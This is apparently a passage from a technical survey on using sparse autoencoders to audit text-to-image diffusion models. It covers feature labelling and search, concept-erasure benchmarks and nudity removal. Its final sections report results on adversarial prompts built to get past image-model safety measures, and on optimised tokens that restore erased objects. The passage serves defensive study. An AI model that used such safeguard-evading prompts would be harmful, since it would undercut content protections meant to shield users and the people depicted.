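Shabalin and colleagues automated this inspection for an SAE with about 64,000 features on Flux Schnell. They painted each feature's activations in blue over its top images and showed them to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that takes both images and text as input. They prompted it to describe the highlighted part of every image and then name a shared pattern. The same model then scored from 0 to 1 how well the description fitted a single image, with instructions to be very critical and to mark down vague answers. SAE features generally scored higher than Flux's individual neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well.

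These scores come from the images that activate a feature most strongly, so a good score doesn't show that the description fits weaker activations, or that the feature stays inactive when the described thing is absent. Shabalin and colleagues warn that the captions may describe something simple, such as colour. A feature for blood could be labelled "red areas", and an auditor skimming thousands of captions would probably miss the feature.

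Tinaz and colleagues object that captions inherit the weaknesses of the model that writes them, which can miscount objects, confuse their positions, and describe things that aren't there. Its answers also depend on how the prompt is worded. Cost also limits how many images the model can examine. Surkov and colleagues used only a few dozen per feature. If something disturbing appears in 1% of the images that activate a feature, a random sample of 30 has about a 74% chance of missing it.

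### An object dictionary without a language model

Tinaz and colleagues instead labelled features by comparing where they are active with the outlines of objects:

1. Generate images from 40,000 prompts that the SAEs had not trained on, and record where each feature is active.
2. Use an image-tagging model to list what each picture contains, a detector to find those objects, and a segmentation model to outline them.
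3. Rescale each feature's activations to run from 0 to 1, and treat every position above 0.1 as active.
4. Compare the active area $A$ with each object's outline $M$, and add the object's name to the feature's dictionary entry if

$$\frac{|A \cap M|}{|A \cup M|} > 0.5$$

The fraction is the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together. If a feature is active at 50 positions, a lawn covers 60, and they share 40, the fraction is 40/70, or 0.57, and the feature's entry gains the word "lawn". One feature's entry included "field", "pasture", "lawn", "golf course" and "football field", which makes the feature's meaning fairly clear.

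Tinaz and colleagues summarised each entry by averaging its words' Word2Vec vectors, which are similar for words used in similar contexts. The words within an entry were less alike at the first denoising step than at the last (0.59 against 0.66 on the paper's measure of agreement), and different features' entries were harder to tell apart. An auditor who wants to catch unexpected content early in generation therefore has to work with vaguer labels.

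The overlap rule also leaves some useful features without a label. A feature for a dog's ears might cover 10 of the dog's 60 positions. Its overlap with "dog" is only 0.17, so it gets no label unless the tagging model names the ears. Styles have no outline, which is one reason the researchers also looked at top images when choosing features for cartoons and paintings.

A bigger problem for an audit is that the labels are limited to words the tagging model already uses. Suppose a feature responds only to people with severe injuries. The tagger may still tag them as "person", and the overlap will be good, so the dictionary will contain a correct but useless label. Even when the tagger produces an unusual word, averaging can hide it. If 99 of an entry's 100 words are "grass" and one is "corpse", the average is almost exactly the vector for "grass". The full list still contains "corpse", so an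 auditor should read an entry's unusual words as well as its summary.

Peng and colleagues define a concept by describing it in ordinary language. If an SAE learned a feature for one memorized portrait, the feature might therefore be labelled only "man in a suit", while its top images might show the copy immediately.

### Searching features with text

An auditor with a concept in mind can search for it instead of reading labels. To find the features involved in an edit, Surkov and colleagues generated two images, such as a pig and a bunny, from the same noise and compared which features were active. D-Scope needs only a text description, without captions for the features. Its researchers tested it on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two diffusion transformers that can generate an image in one step.

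To build the search index, they generated 10,000 images and found the position in each image where a given feature was most active. For every feature, they kept the 64 images with the strongest activations and cut a small patch around that position in each. SigLIP 2, which encodes images and text in a shared space as CLIP does, converted each patch into a vector. A weighted average of these vectors, called the visual centroid, then represents the feature:

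$$v_i = \mathrm{normalise}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,e_{ij}\right)$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the vector for patch $j$ and $a_{ij}$ is the feature's activation there, so patches with stronger activations count for more. Normalising scales the result to length 1.

In direct retrieval, SigLIP 2 encodes the query and the search returns the feature whose centroid is most similar. This can go wrong when a query names both an object and an attribute. For "red dress", direct retrieval can favour a feature for dresses of any colour. Contrastive retrieval subtracts the vector for a plainer description before searching:

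$$r = \mathrm{normalise}\big(t(\text{red dress}) - t(\text{dress})\big)$$

where $t$ is the text encoding. In a simplified space with one axis for dresses and one for redness, suppose "dress" is (1, 0) and "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6). Direct retrieval gives a dress feature at (1, 0) a score of 0.8 and a red feature at (0, 1) a score of 0.6, so it picks the dress feature. The contrastive query is about (−0.32, 0.95), which strongly favours the red feature.

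The search always returns the closest feature, even if nothing in the dictionary fits the query. The auditor can check for this by looking at the 64 patches behind any result. But text search still requires someone to name the concept first, as a concept slider does.

### Features that never reach the index

D-Scope indexes a feature only if it is active in at least 64 of the 10,000 images. Something that appears in 1 image out of 1,000 would turn up in about ten of them, so a feature specific to it would almost certainly be left out. The feature would still have a "card" showing its patches, but no text query could return it. The rule is sensible for editing, because an average of a few patches may be unreliable, but it excludes some of the features most likely to represent rare content.

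Across the 30 indexed SAEs, only 41.3% of features qualified. Each SAE had a dictionary of 18,432 features, but the indexes ranged from 373 to 18,298 features. These differences come partly from how each SAE was trained. The researchers studied training in 150 SAEs covering both image models, five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations or initialising the SAE.

The study compared explained variance with two measures of the dictionary. The first is the share of features active at least once in the last 256,000 activations before the end of training or an earlier selected checkpoint. The second, evidence coverage, is the share of 184 sampled features that were active in at least 64 of 1,000 images. The table shows TopK SAEs for Nitro-1-PixArt with mean centring, which means their offset started at the average activation.

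| Layer | Explained variance | Features in use | Evidence coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.97% | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 98.6% | 95.7% | 75.5% |
| 14 | 97.3% | 95.5% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 96.2% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| 26 | 94.5% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The SAE that reproduced the activations best had almost no features with enough images to search. The SAE without centring at the same layer had the same explained variance but used only 1.5% of its features. Centring increased the share of features in use in every comparison. Consistent top images can also be misleading, because the similarity score includes only features that already have enough images. Mean-centred JumpReLU SAEs, in which every feature has its own activation threshold, had slightly more similar patches for each feature than mean-centred TopK SAEs, but their median coverage was 6%, compared with 75% for TopK.

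A good dictionary can have low coverage. A feature for giraffes, for example, should be inactive in nearly all images, so it would fail a test that requires it to appear in 6.4% of them. At layer 14, the SAE in the table had 52% coverage with 1,000 images, but 98.7% of its features qualified for the index with 10,000. An auditor can therefore recover rarer features by generating more images, though a feature active in 1 image out of 10,000 would need about 640,000 images to reach 64 examples.

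### Do the retrieved features change the image?

D-Scope also tested whether adding a retrieved feature produces the requested change. Its benchmark places each of 100 targets, such as a red dress or an open umbrella, in ten contexts, for a total of 1,000 cases. In half of the contexts, the original prompt doesn't specify the attribute, and in the other half it specifies a different one, such as a green dress. A segmentation model outlines the object, and the edit adds one feature's direction inside the outline at every denoising step.

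They compared this with a reference method that uses more information. It generates the target image from a full description, averages the activations inside the object's outline separately for the original and target images, and uses the difference between the two averages as its direction. The score is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the query.

With contrastive retrieval, the best SAE achieved 86% of the reference method's gain on SANA-Sprint, 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt and 86% on SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled. Averaged over 15 SAEs, the figures were 79%, 69% and 82%. Contrastive retrieval beat direct retrieval in all 45 comparisons, raising the average gain by about 40% on SANA-Sprint and 11% on Nitro-1-PixArt. But it didn't reliably protect the rest of the picture, and on SANA, for every SAE, it changed more of the surroundings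 than direct retrieval did.

These percentages are optimistic because the researchers tried ten strengths in every case and kept the one with the highest SigLIP 2 score. Picking the best of ten scores tends to produce a gain even from a poor direction, and the benchmark has no randomly chosen features to measure this effect. The reference method had the same advantage, but a user who had to choose one strength in advance would do worse. The researchers also used SigLIP 2 both to choose the feature and to measure the result, so an edit that suited SigLIP 2's quirks could score well without looking right to a person.

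The benchmark is reasonable evidence that auditors can use text to find features for familiar attributes. Its targets are everyday colours, materials, patterns and shapes, so it doesn't test unsafe content. However, the researchers separately used one SANA-Sprint feature to detect nudity.

### The cost of searching for a concept

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) distinguishes between finding the concept that matches a feature and finding the features that match a concept. It does the second, using Surkov and colleagues' SAEs for SDXL Turbo. It starts with 25 images of the named object and a segmentation model that outlines the object in each. It ranks features by how much larger their share of total activation is inside these outlines than inside the outlines of other objects. A binary search then looks for the smallest number of top-ranked features that let a simple classifier distinguish the object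 from its background almost as accurately as it can with all the features. A second classifier, which takes the original activations as input, sets the strength for removing or adding the object, so the search needs no further images.

Searching with ESSI took about 28 trillion arithmetic operations per concept. Baker estimates 56,000 trillion for CASL and 250,000 trillion for SAeUron, which generates many images while testing different numbers of features and strengths. Searching for 350 concepts with ESSI would therefore take less than a fifth of the computation that CASL needs for one. Two older feature-selection methods needed just as little computation when Baker ran them on the same saved activations and outlines, so the reduction comes mainly from avoiding repeated image generation.

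ESSI's search took less computation than SAeUron's but gave somewhat weaker results. Averaged over 20 objects, ESSI removed the object from 68% of images, compared with 72% for SAeUron. When both methods tested strengths on generated images, ESSI removed 83% and SAeUron 94%, but ESSI's total computation rose to about an eighth of SAeUron's. Other objects nearly always survived in both cases. For adding an object, ESSI scored best of any method when it reused the strength tested for removal, but its fully automatic version scored below SAeUron's.

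Some failures don't show in the averages. For "human", ESSI scored 0.51 on a combined measure of removal and preservation, where leaving every image unchanged would score about 0.5. Baker suggests that some concepts may not be present in every layer. ESSI also requires a named object that the segmentation model can outline, so it makes a long list of known concepts practical to work through but doesn't identify new ones to add.

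### Reading features without a query

An auditor who doesn't want to name a concept needs another way to choose what to read first. Tinaz and colleagues listed the ten features with the highest average activation in an image. These included the plate, food and background for a meal, and the face, hat and suit for a portrait. The list describes the picture well, but it puts prominent and mostly ordinary content first. They also tried listing the features whose activations varied least between images, which brought up the meaningless features for corners and edges.

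Reading the rarest features first is more promising for unexpected content. In one of D-Scope's SAEs for SANA-Sprint, 16,232 features were active in at least one catalogue image, but 478 of them were active in too few images to be indexed. Inspecting those 478 at 30 seconds each would take about four hours. D-Scope doesn't report what they contain, and many may be noise or harmless subjects that the prompts seldom mentioned. Reading rare features also wouldn't reveal a link between two common ones, such as those for a nationality and for nudity.

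An auditor could also look for features that don't match the prompt. Tinaz and colleagues compared features' word vectors with the nouns in a prompt to predict where objects would appear. An auditor could use the same comparison to list strongly active features that resemble none of the nouns, but Tinaz and colleagues didn't test that. Most pictures contain many things that the prompt leaves out, such as sky, walls and clothing, so the auditor would also have to discount features that are common for similar prompts. The method would depend heavily on the labels. If a feature for naked people is labelled "person" in the dictionary, it will match a prompt about a person and never appear on the list.

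Comparing two groups of images avoids labels altogether. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, took each feature's strongest activation in every image and measured how well it separated the groups:

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, and $U$ is the number of pairs in which the image from the first group has the higher activation, with ties counted as half. The fraction is therefore an AUROC, and selectivity ranges from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation).

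For pairs of butterfly subspecies that look almost alike, features with high selectivity matched markings that experts use to tell them apart, although the method received only the subspecies names. This is the best tested of these ways of ordering features, but the test used DINOv3, a model that analyses images rather than generating them. Beattie and colleagues also tested only whether the method could rediscover known traits, and left finding unknown ones to future work. The method's usefulness depends on what the SAE has learned. In a separate test on ordinary scenes, only 26% of object categories had an SAE feature that matched them reasonably well, compared with 8% for principal components.

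An auditor could use the same score to compare a model's images for one nationality with its images for others, without mentioning nudity, or to compare real images with generated ones. If a nudity feature is equally active in every image that shows nudity and inactive in the rest, its selectivity is the difference between the two groups' rates of nudity. Schramowski and colleagues' figures of about 75% for Japan and 35% on average would give a selectivity of 0.40, which is probably high enough to notice. A feature for something that appeared in 1% of one group and never in the other would score only 0.01, and could easily be lost among features that differ by chance.

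## Detecting and changing a known concept: the two approaches compared

An auditor who can already name a concept, such as a hat or a style of painting, can look for it with either approach. Researchers have compared the two mainly by using them to add a concept to an image, remove it, or move it from one image to another. Few of these comparisons give both approaches the same model and tuning. Several of the best-scoring methods also mix the approaches by using prompts or labels to choose or train the features.

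### Moving a concept from one image to another

Surkov and colleagues designed RIEBench to test whether SAE features can capture one visual difference without changing the rest of the picture. In each case, SDXL Turbo generates two pictures, such as one of a pig and one of a bunny, from the same noise and prompts that differ in one respect. A segmentation model outlines the two animals. The researchers then generate the bunny picture again, adding features active on the pig and subtracting features active on the bunny.

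The prompts come from an older image-editing benchmark and cover nine kinds of edit: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style. The researchers reviewed 50 cases of each kind and kept 296 of the 450, those in which both pictures matched their prompts and the outlines were right.

They compared the SAE features with two alternatives. The first transfers individual neurons. Each block has 51,200 of these, ten times the number of SAE features. The second, activation steering, adds the block's whole update from the pig's region and subtracts its whole update from the bunny's. This method uses a simple prompt-defined direction, calculated from a single pair of images.

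For eight of the nine kinds of edit, SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt (by CLIP similarity) at the same LPIPS distance from the original. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often moved to another part of the picture. This comparison is fairer than most because the researchers tried a range of strengths and numbers of features and compared the resulting curves, so no method depended on one well-chosen setting.

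Steering still did well. An SAE that transfers all its active features at normal strength does the same thing as steering, apart from whatever it fails to reconstruct, so its advantage must come from leaving some features out. But a direction calculated from prompts can also leave things out. Haas and colleagues averaged over many images and removed the part of one direction that lay along another, and Gandikota and colleagues used preservation prompts. RIEBench tests neither method and includes no concept sliders, so it shows that SAE features beat a basic prompt-defined direction, but not whether they beat a more refined one.

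RIEBench also made the task easier for features. For every case, the researchers generated a picture of the desired result and could then transfer 100 or more features chosen for that pair of images. D-Scope's benchmark was harder in this respect because it allowed only one feature, found by text search. Features chosen this way performed worse than a direction taken from paired images. A single general-purpose "pig" feature might therefore do much worse than the RIEBench curves suggest.

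### Mixing features with prompts and labels

*CASL* is the most direct comparison between SAE features and concept sliders. It trains an SAE with 65,536 features at the bottleneck of a U-Net that generates faces. For each concept, it then learns a matrix $U$ that turns the feature activations $z$ into an edit:

$$\Delta h = Uz + b$$

The training signal comes from CLIP and a pair of descriptions such as "face" and "smiling face", much as in Kwon and colleagues' method. After training, CASL picks the feature $i$ with the largest weight in $U$ and uses only that one:

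$$\Delta h = \alpha\, z_i\, u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the column of $U$ for that feature, and $\alpha$ scales the edit. The feature's activation $z_i$ determines where in the picture the edit applies and how strongly, but $u_i$ comes from the pair of descriptions and isn't the feature's decoder direction. CASL is therefore partly a prompt-defined method, and its results can't separate the autoencoder's contribution from that of the descriptions.

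The researchers measured edits with a classifier that scores 40 facial attributes. They divided the average change in the intended attribute by the average change in the others. A ratio of 1 means the edit changed the intended attribute no more than it changed the others on average.

| Edit | CASL | Kwon and colleagues' method | Concept Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.20 | 0.95 |
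| Big nose | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 | 0.94 |
| Beard | 2.16 | 1.74 | 0.92 |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.17 | 0.76 |

The sliders' scores seem too low to reflect the method fairly. By these scores, the smile slider changes smiling less than it changes the average attribute, which would make it useless. The set-up probably explains much of this. The sliders ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a general model, with the prompt "a photo of a person", while CASL ran on a model trained only on faces. The researchers applied the sliders at strengths from 1 to 128, although the original evaluation used −3 to 3, and they chose CASL's strength for each attribute by looking at the results. Each score also comes from only 32 images, and results vary widely between images (CASL's 4.47 has a standard deviation of 2.3).

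CASL is more directly comparable to Kwon and colleagues' method, because both edit the bottleneck of a face model. CASL's lead over that method is smaller, and it used 1,000 training images per concept, compared with 100 for the older method.

Results for other subjects also suggest that the set-up worsened the sliders' scores. On faces, the sliders' LPIPS distance was between 0.49 and 0.57, compared with 0.19 to 0.31 for CASL. On churches, the two methods were close, at 0.26 to 0.28 for the sliders and 0.24 to 0.26 for CASL.

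The ranking of methods also depends on the classifier. With ResNet18, which the table uses, CASL beat all five other editing methods on every attribute. With a vision transformer, CASL came first for only one attribute, and the sliders beat it for youth (1.33 against 1.20). CASL still scored higher than the sliders on the other four attributes, though only barely for beards. The researchers advise against comparing these ratios across classifiers.

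Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *SAEdit*, put the SAE in a different place. They trained it on the output of T5, a text encoder that Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 both use. To make a direction for laughing, they encode "a woman" and "a woman laughing", take each feature's highest activation across the words of each prompt, and calculate the ratio

$$R_i = \frac{z_i^{\text{target}}}{z_i^{\text{source}} + \varepsilon}$$

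where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They keep only features whose ratio exceeds a set fraction of the largest one. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the cut-off is half the largest ratio. A feature for women stays at 5 in both prompts, one for crowds rises from 2 to 3, and one for laughter rises from 0 to 3. Their ratios are about 1, 1.4 and 30, so only the laughter feature survives.

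A language model then writes many more pairs with the same difference, and a singular value decomposition extracts the direction they have most in common. The user adds this direction to the encoding of a single word, which can make a woman in the picture laugh without making the child beside her laugh too. The direction's strength grows exponentially over the denoising steps, up to a limit, so the early layout stays almost unchanged. In Kamenetsky and colleagues' examples, the plain difference between the two encodings sometimes had too little effect or changed unrelated parts of the scene, and the SAE version avoided both problems. The same directions worked in both image models without further training.

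SAEdit still starts with a pair of prompts, like a concept slider, and uses the SAE to clean up the result. Like Text Slider, it does not use the image model's activations. An auditor might learn more from the features that SAEdit discards. If the "crowd" feature becomes more active whenever a prompt mentions laughing, the text encoder links the two, and the auditor can see this in the list of features before applying the cut-off.

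### Erasing styles and objects

Concept erasure has produced the largest set of comparable numbers, because many researchers use the same benchmark. UnlearnCanvas provides a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw 20 kinds of object in 50 styles. After a method erases one concept, image classifiers measure three things:

- how often they fail to recognise the erased concept in pictures that should have contained it
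- how often they recognise other concepts of the same kind, such as other objects
- how often they recognise concepts of the other kind, such as the style of a picture after the erasure of an object.

The overall score is the average of the three measures. If the classifiers made few mistakes on the original pictures, a method that did nothing would score close to 0% on the first measure and close to 100% on the other two, for an average of about 67%. Any method that scores below that does worse than leaving the model unchanged.

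Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained one SAE for objects and another for styles, each with 20,480 features, on activations from all 50 denoising steps. To find the features for a concept $c$, they compare images that contain it with images that don't. If $\mu_i(c)$ is the average activation of feature $i$ with the concept and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ is its average without, the score at a given step is

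$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

Each fraction is the feature's share of all the activation in the SAE. Suppose a feature averages 4 out of a total of 40 in pictures of horses and 0.5 out of 50 in other pictures. Its shares are 10% and 1%, so its score is 0.09. A feature for grass that takes 20% of the total in both groups scores 0, even though it's more active than the horse feature. Most features score close to zero. SAeUron uses only the highest-scoring features, one per step for a style and about two for an object.

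During generation, SAeUron checks whether a chosen feature is more active than its average over all the test prompts. If it is, SAeUron replaces the activation $z_i$ with

$$z_i' = \gamma_c\, \mu_i(c)\, z_i$$

where the multiplier $\gamma_c$ is negative. If a cat feature has an activation of 2, an average of 0.5 on pictures of cats and a multiplier of −30, its new activation is −30. Setting it to zero would remove only that feature's contribution, and other features might still carry part of the concept. A negative value also pushes the activation away from cats. The decoder then turns the altered features back into an activation, and SAeUron adds back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct.

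The table compares SAeUron's average scores with those of three methods that change the image model's weights. ESD, an earlier method from Gandikota and colleagues, fine-tunes the model to move away from its own prediction for a prompt. This makes it the most similar of the three to a concept slider. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights for a named concept, and SalUn fine-tunes the weights that matter most for the concept.

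| Method | Erasing styles | Erasing objects |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 97.9% | 83.7% |
| ESD | 91.2% | 64.1% |
| UCE | 68.8% | 56.1% |
| SalUn | 90.6% | 94.3% |

SAeUron did better than both prompt-defined methods, ESD and UCE, in both tasks. When erasing objects, ESD and UCE scored below the 67% that the unchanged model gets. They removed the target over 90% of the time but also damaged much of the other content. After ESD, the classifiers recognised only 56% of the other objects and 44% of the styles. SalUn, which doesn't use an SAE, erased objects best.

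SAeUron had advantages that an auditor usually wouldn't. Cywiński and Deja trained its SAEs on 81,600 prompts written about the same objects and styles as the benchmark, so each style appeared in about 2% of the training data. They also tuned the settings separately for each object, with multipliers from −1 for flames and waterfalls to −30 for cats and frogs. They took the competing methods' results from the benchmark's paper. The results for styles are more convincing because one setting worked for all 50.

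SAeUron tests what happens without such well-matched training by leaving half of the styles out of the SAE's data. The method succeeded 99.8% of the time when removing styles the SAE had seen and 51% of the time when removing the others. Erasing an unseen style also did more harm to the remaining styles. It is impressive that the SAE worked at all on unseen styles, but an auditor who fails to find or remove a concept with an SAE can't conclude much from the failure, even when the concept is as visible as an artistic style.

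The classifiers can also be misleading. In one test, an attack added five optimised tokens to each prompt to bring back an erased object, and it often succeeded according to the classifier. Cywiński and Deja argue that the object usually did not reappear. The classifier must choose one of the 20 objects even when the picture contains none of them, so an attack can be counted as successful by chance. CLIP similarity between the pictures and the erased object's name barely rose, from 0.233 to 0.240.

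### Detection without steering

UnlearnCanvas would count a grey blob as a successful erasure of "horse", because the image contains no horse. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) found that SAE-based erasure often produces such images. A vision-language model flagged visible damage in 57% of SAeUron's images, compared with 2% of the unaltered model's.

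They traced the damage to the large negative multipliers. With a typical multiplier, 28% of the values in SAeUron's altered activations fell outside the range that the image model normally produces. The altered vectors could also be about ten times as long as normal. Later layers of the network have never received such inputs, so their output is unpredictable. Smaller multipliers caused less damage but often left the object in the picture.

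Cassano and colleagues therefore proposed using the SAE only to find the object:

1. Select the features for the unwanted concept with SAeUron's score.
2. At each denoising step, mark every image position where one of these features is more active than its average, along with the neighbouring positions.
3. Replace the activation at each marked position with one from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same picture.

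The replacements come from the image model itself, so they stay much closer to its normal range, and there is no multiplier to tune. Cassano and colleagues tested this patch replacement on SAeUron and on two SAEs trained with concept labels, SAEmnesia and G-SAE. SAEmnesia, their own earlier method, ties each listed concept to a single feature. G-SAE, which other researchers developed for language models, trains chosen features to match labels.

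| SAE | Average, steering | Average, replacement | Damaged images, steering | Damaged images, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 82.29% | 84.35% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 91.51% | 93.45% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 89.94% | 95.33% | 43.1% | 22.5% |

Their average for SAeUron with steering differs slightly from the one Cywiński and Deja reported. The best result, 95.33%, is 3.82 percentage points above SAEmnesia, previously the best SAE-based method for erasing objects. But it is only about one point above SalUn, an existing method that doesn't need an SAE, so most of the improvement went to catching up with SalUn.

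Compared with steering, patch replacement mainly helped by protecting the rest of the picture. With SAeUron and SAEmnesia, it removed the target slightly less often, but the classifiers recognised the original style about ten percentage points more often. With G-SAE, however, it raised successful removals from 78% to 94%.

The difference in quality was even larger in people's judgments than in the vision-language model's. Eighteen volunteers judged a sample of images, and the majority found damage in 91% of the SAEmnesia images and 10% of the patch-replacement images. In a second study, participants who had a preference chose the patch-replacement image 95.5% of the time, though in about a fifth of all comparisons they thought both images looked bad.

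Cassano and colleagues conclude that SAE features are good for detecting concepts and poor for changing them, but they didn't test concept sliders or directions from pairs of prompts. Adding enough of any vector will push activations out of their normal range. The experiments show that very strong interventions are harmful, but they don't show that a prompt-defined direction would have erased the same objects with less damage.

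The evidence for accurate detection is also less complete than the title suggests. It consists mostly of example pictures, in which the marked positions closely follow the object, and the success of the replacements. When the researchers marked only the positions where SAeUron's features were active, they removed the object 49% of the time, compared with 85% when they also marked the neighbouring positions. Either the features missed parts of the object, or the positions around its edges held enough information for the model to draw it again.

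CASL gives a more direct measure. It trains classifiers to recognise facial attributes in balanced sets of images, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Attribute | One feature | Four features | Sixteen features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67% | 85% | 99% |
| Big nose | 68% | 74% | 82% |
| Young | 66% | 76% | 86% |
| No beard | 76% | 85% | 93% |
| Blond hair | 68% | 84% | 94% |

Even after training with labels and descriptions, the best single feature for an attribute was a mediocre detector. An auditor should probably combine several features and test the combination on labelled images before relying on it. Cywiński and Deja also found that randomly chosen features could identify objects well above chance, so a feature can help predict a concept without representing it.

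The least successful test used an SAE that had not been trained around the benchmark. Cassano and colleagues applied one of Surkov and colleagues' SAEs for SDXL Turbo to the same objects. Steering pushed 84% of the numbers out of range and damaged 61% of the images, yet the classifier missed the erased object only 14% of the time. It missed objects that nobody had tried to erase about as often, so steering removed practically nothing. Patch replacement damaged only 8% of images but was no better at removing objects.

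That failure may be weak evidence about general-purpose SAEs, because the researchers used the "style" block, whereas Surkov and colleagues had found that edits to objects depend mostly on the "detail" block. The test is worth repeating on the "detail" block, since an auditor looking for varied or unforeseen content would need a general-purpose SAE.

### What labels add and what they cost

SAEmnesia's average was 9 points higher than SAeUron's on the same benchmark, with steering in both cases. Labels evidently help an SAE keep a concept in a single feature. Without them, the training objective doesn't prevent an SAE from splitting "cat" among features for ears, fur and whiskers, and switching off one of those features may leave a recognisable cat.

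Labels help only with concepts that someone has listed. An auditor who has labelled images can also skip the SAE and train a simple classifier on the image model's activations. The erasure studies don't include such a classifier, although it is the natural comparison for detection and similar classifiers have been hard to beat in language models.

### Do sparse autoencoders lose when the concept is known?

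Peng and colleagues base their distinction between known and unknown concepts on two large evaluations of language models. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and another on SAE features of the same activations. The classifier trained on SAE features did no better, even when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

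In the second evaluation, Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts and a smaller Gemma model. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did, including a linear classifier and asking a language model whether the text contained the concept. For steering, asking the model to include a concept and fine-tuning it both worked better than increasing the matching SAE feature.

Peng and colleagues explain the detection result by pointing out that the SAE's version of an activation can't contain more information than the activation itself, and usually contains less. They explain the steering result by language models' extensive training in following instructions, which makes a written request hard to outperform.

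The argument about information isn't decisive on its own, because a simple classifier can't use all the information an activation contains. In Shi and colleagues' example, a decoder that set negative values to zero recovered far more than any linear one. An SAE's encoder also sets negative values to zero, so it could make a concept easier to detect, but results on the 113 tasks suggest that it seldom does, at least in language models.

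The explanation for steering applies less well to image models. Stable Diffusion was trained on captions, which are poorly suited to requesting a slightly wider smile or the same picture without the horse. Prompting is therefore a weaker alternative than it is in language models.

SAEs have had mixed results on known concepts in image models. SAeUron beat ESD and UCE, and SAE features did better than basic steering on RIEBench. But SalUn beat SAeUron at erasing objects, and Yeung and colleagues steered about as well with a vector calculated without an SAE. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the positive results, including SAeUron's, and don't claim that SAEs must fail at such tasks.

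There is little evidence from image models on which approach detects a known concept better. Yeung and colleagues' attempt to predict the kind of edit was the closest to the language-model test, but neither SAE features nor the original activations did much better than guessing. For now, an auditor with a named concept and some labelled images has good reason to try a simple classifier on the activations first, and to use an SAE if the SAE does measurably better.

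The more important half of Peng and colleagues' argument is that an SAE can list concepts nobody specified. One of their main examples is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. In the other main example, Lindsey and colleagues studied a language model writing a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended with that word, suggesting that the model had planned the rhyme.

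Peng and colleagues also explain why unreliable features do less harm in this kind of work. Once a feature has suggested a concept, a researcher can check the concept directly against the data. If headlines expressing surprise don't get more clicks, the researcher drops the idea and has lost only a little time.

This protects against false leads but not omissions. If the dictionary has no feature for some content, researchers get no suggestion to check. SAeUron's results on unseen styles show how much can depend on the SAE's training data, and Paulo and Belrose's comparison of seeds suggests that chance also plays a part. Someone also has to recognise what a feature represents, which is harder with images than with headlines because a feature's top images don't come with words that describe what they share.

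In both examples, the researchers also had something to narrow the search. Movva and colleagues knew how many clicks each headline received, and Lindsey and colleagues were studying one particular couplet. An auditor has a similar starting point only after finding a disturbing picture.

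## Finding unsafe imagery

Researchers have tested unsafe imagery, particularly nudity, more than any other kind of unexpected content. Their experiments usually measure how well a method removes or recognises nudity, so how they chose the feature or direction matters as much as the score. If they chose it using the word "naked" or labelled pictures, a good result confirms that the model represents nudity, but not that the method would have revealed nudity to an auditor who wasn't looking for it.

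Most of these experiments use I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected. The NudeNet detector then checks the generated images for exposed body parts.

### Removing nudity through the text encoder

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures without changing the image model. They trained an SAE with 3,072 features on the text encoder's activations, then wrote a short list of words for nakedness and parts of the body. If $x$ is the encoding of a user's prompt and $z_C$ holds the feature activations for the word list, the steered encoding is

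$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \lambda\, W_{\text{dec}}\, z_C$$

where $W_{\text{dec}}$ contains the decoder directions and $\lambda$ is negative, usually −0.5. Nobody selects or inspects individual features, because the formula uses every feature that the word list activates. If the SAE rebuilt the word list's encoding perfectly, the formula would simply subtract half of that encoding, apart from a fixed offset. The method is therefore close to an ordinary prompt-defined direction, with the SAE acting as a filter. Subtracting the encoding without an SAE would show how much the filter adds, but their main comparison doesn't include that test.

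NudeNet detected nudity in 0.36% of the steered I2P images, compared with 17.8% of the original model's. With one image per prompt, that is about 17 images instead of 837. A negative prompt, a standard option that guides generation away from a list of words, reduced the number to about 35. The SAE result is less convincing because Kim and Ghadiyaram had trained the SAE on the same 4,703 prompts.

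Their results on four sets of adversarial prompts are stronger evidence. Other researchers had designed these prompts to get past safety measures, and the SAE had not been trained on them. On average, the original model produced nudity for 87% of these prompts, a negative prompt reduced this to 27%, and Concept Steerers reduced it to 4.3%. Steering did little harm to safe images. When 22 volunteers compared safe images with and without steering, they chose the steered image 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9% of the time.

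The method adds the same vector to every prompt, harmless or not, so it can remove nudity without identifying any of the prompts that would have produced it. To find those prompts, an auditor would have to generate each picture with and without steering and look for large differences.

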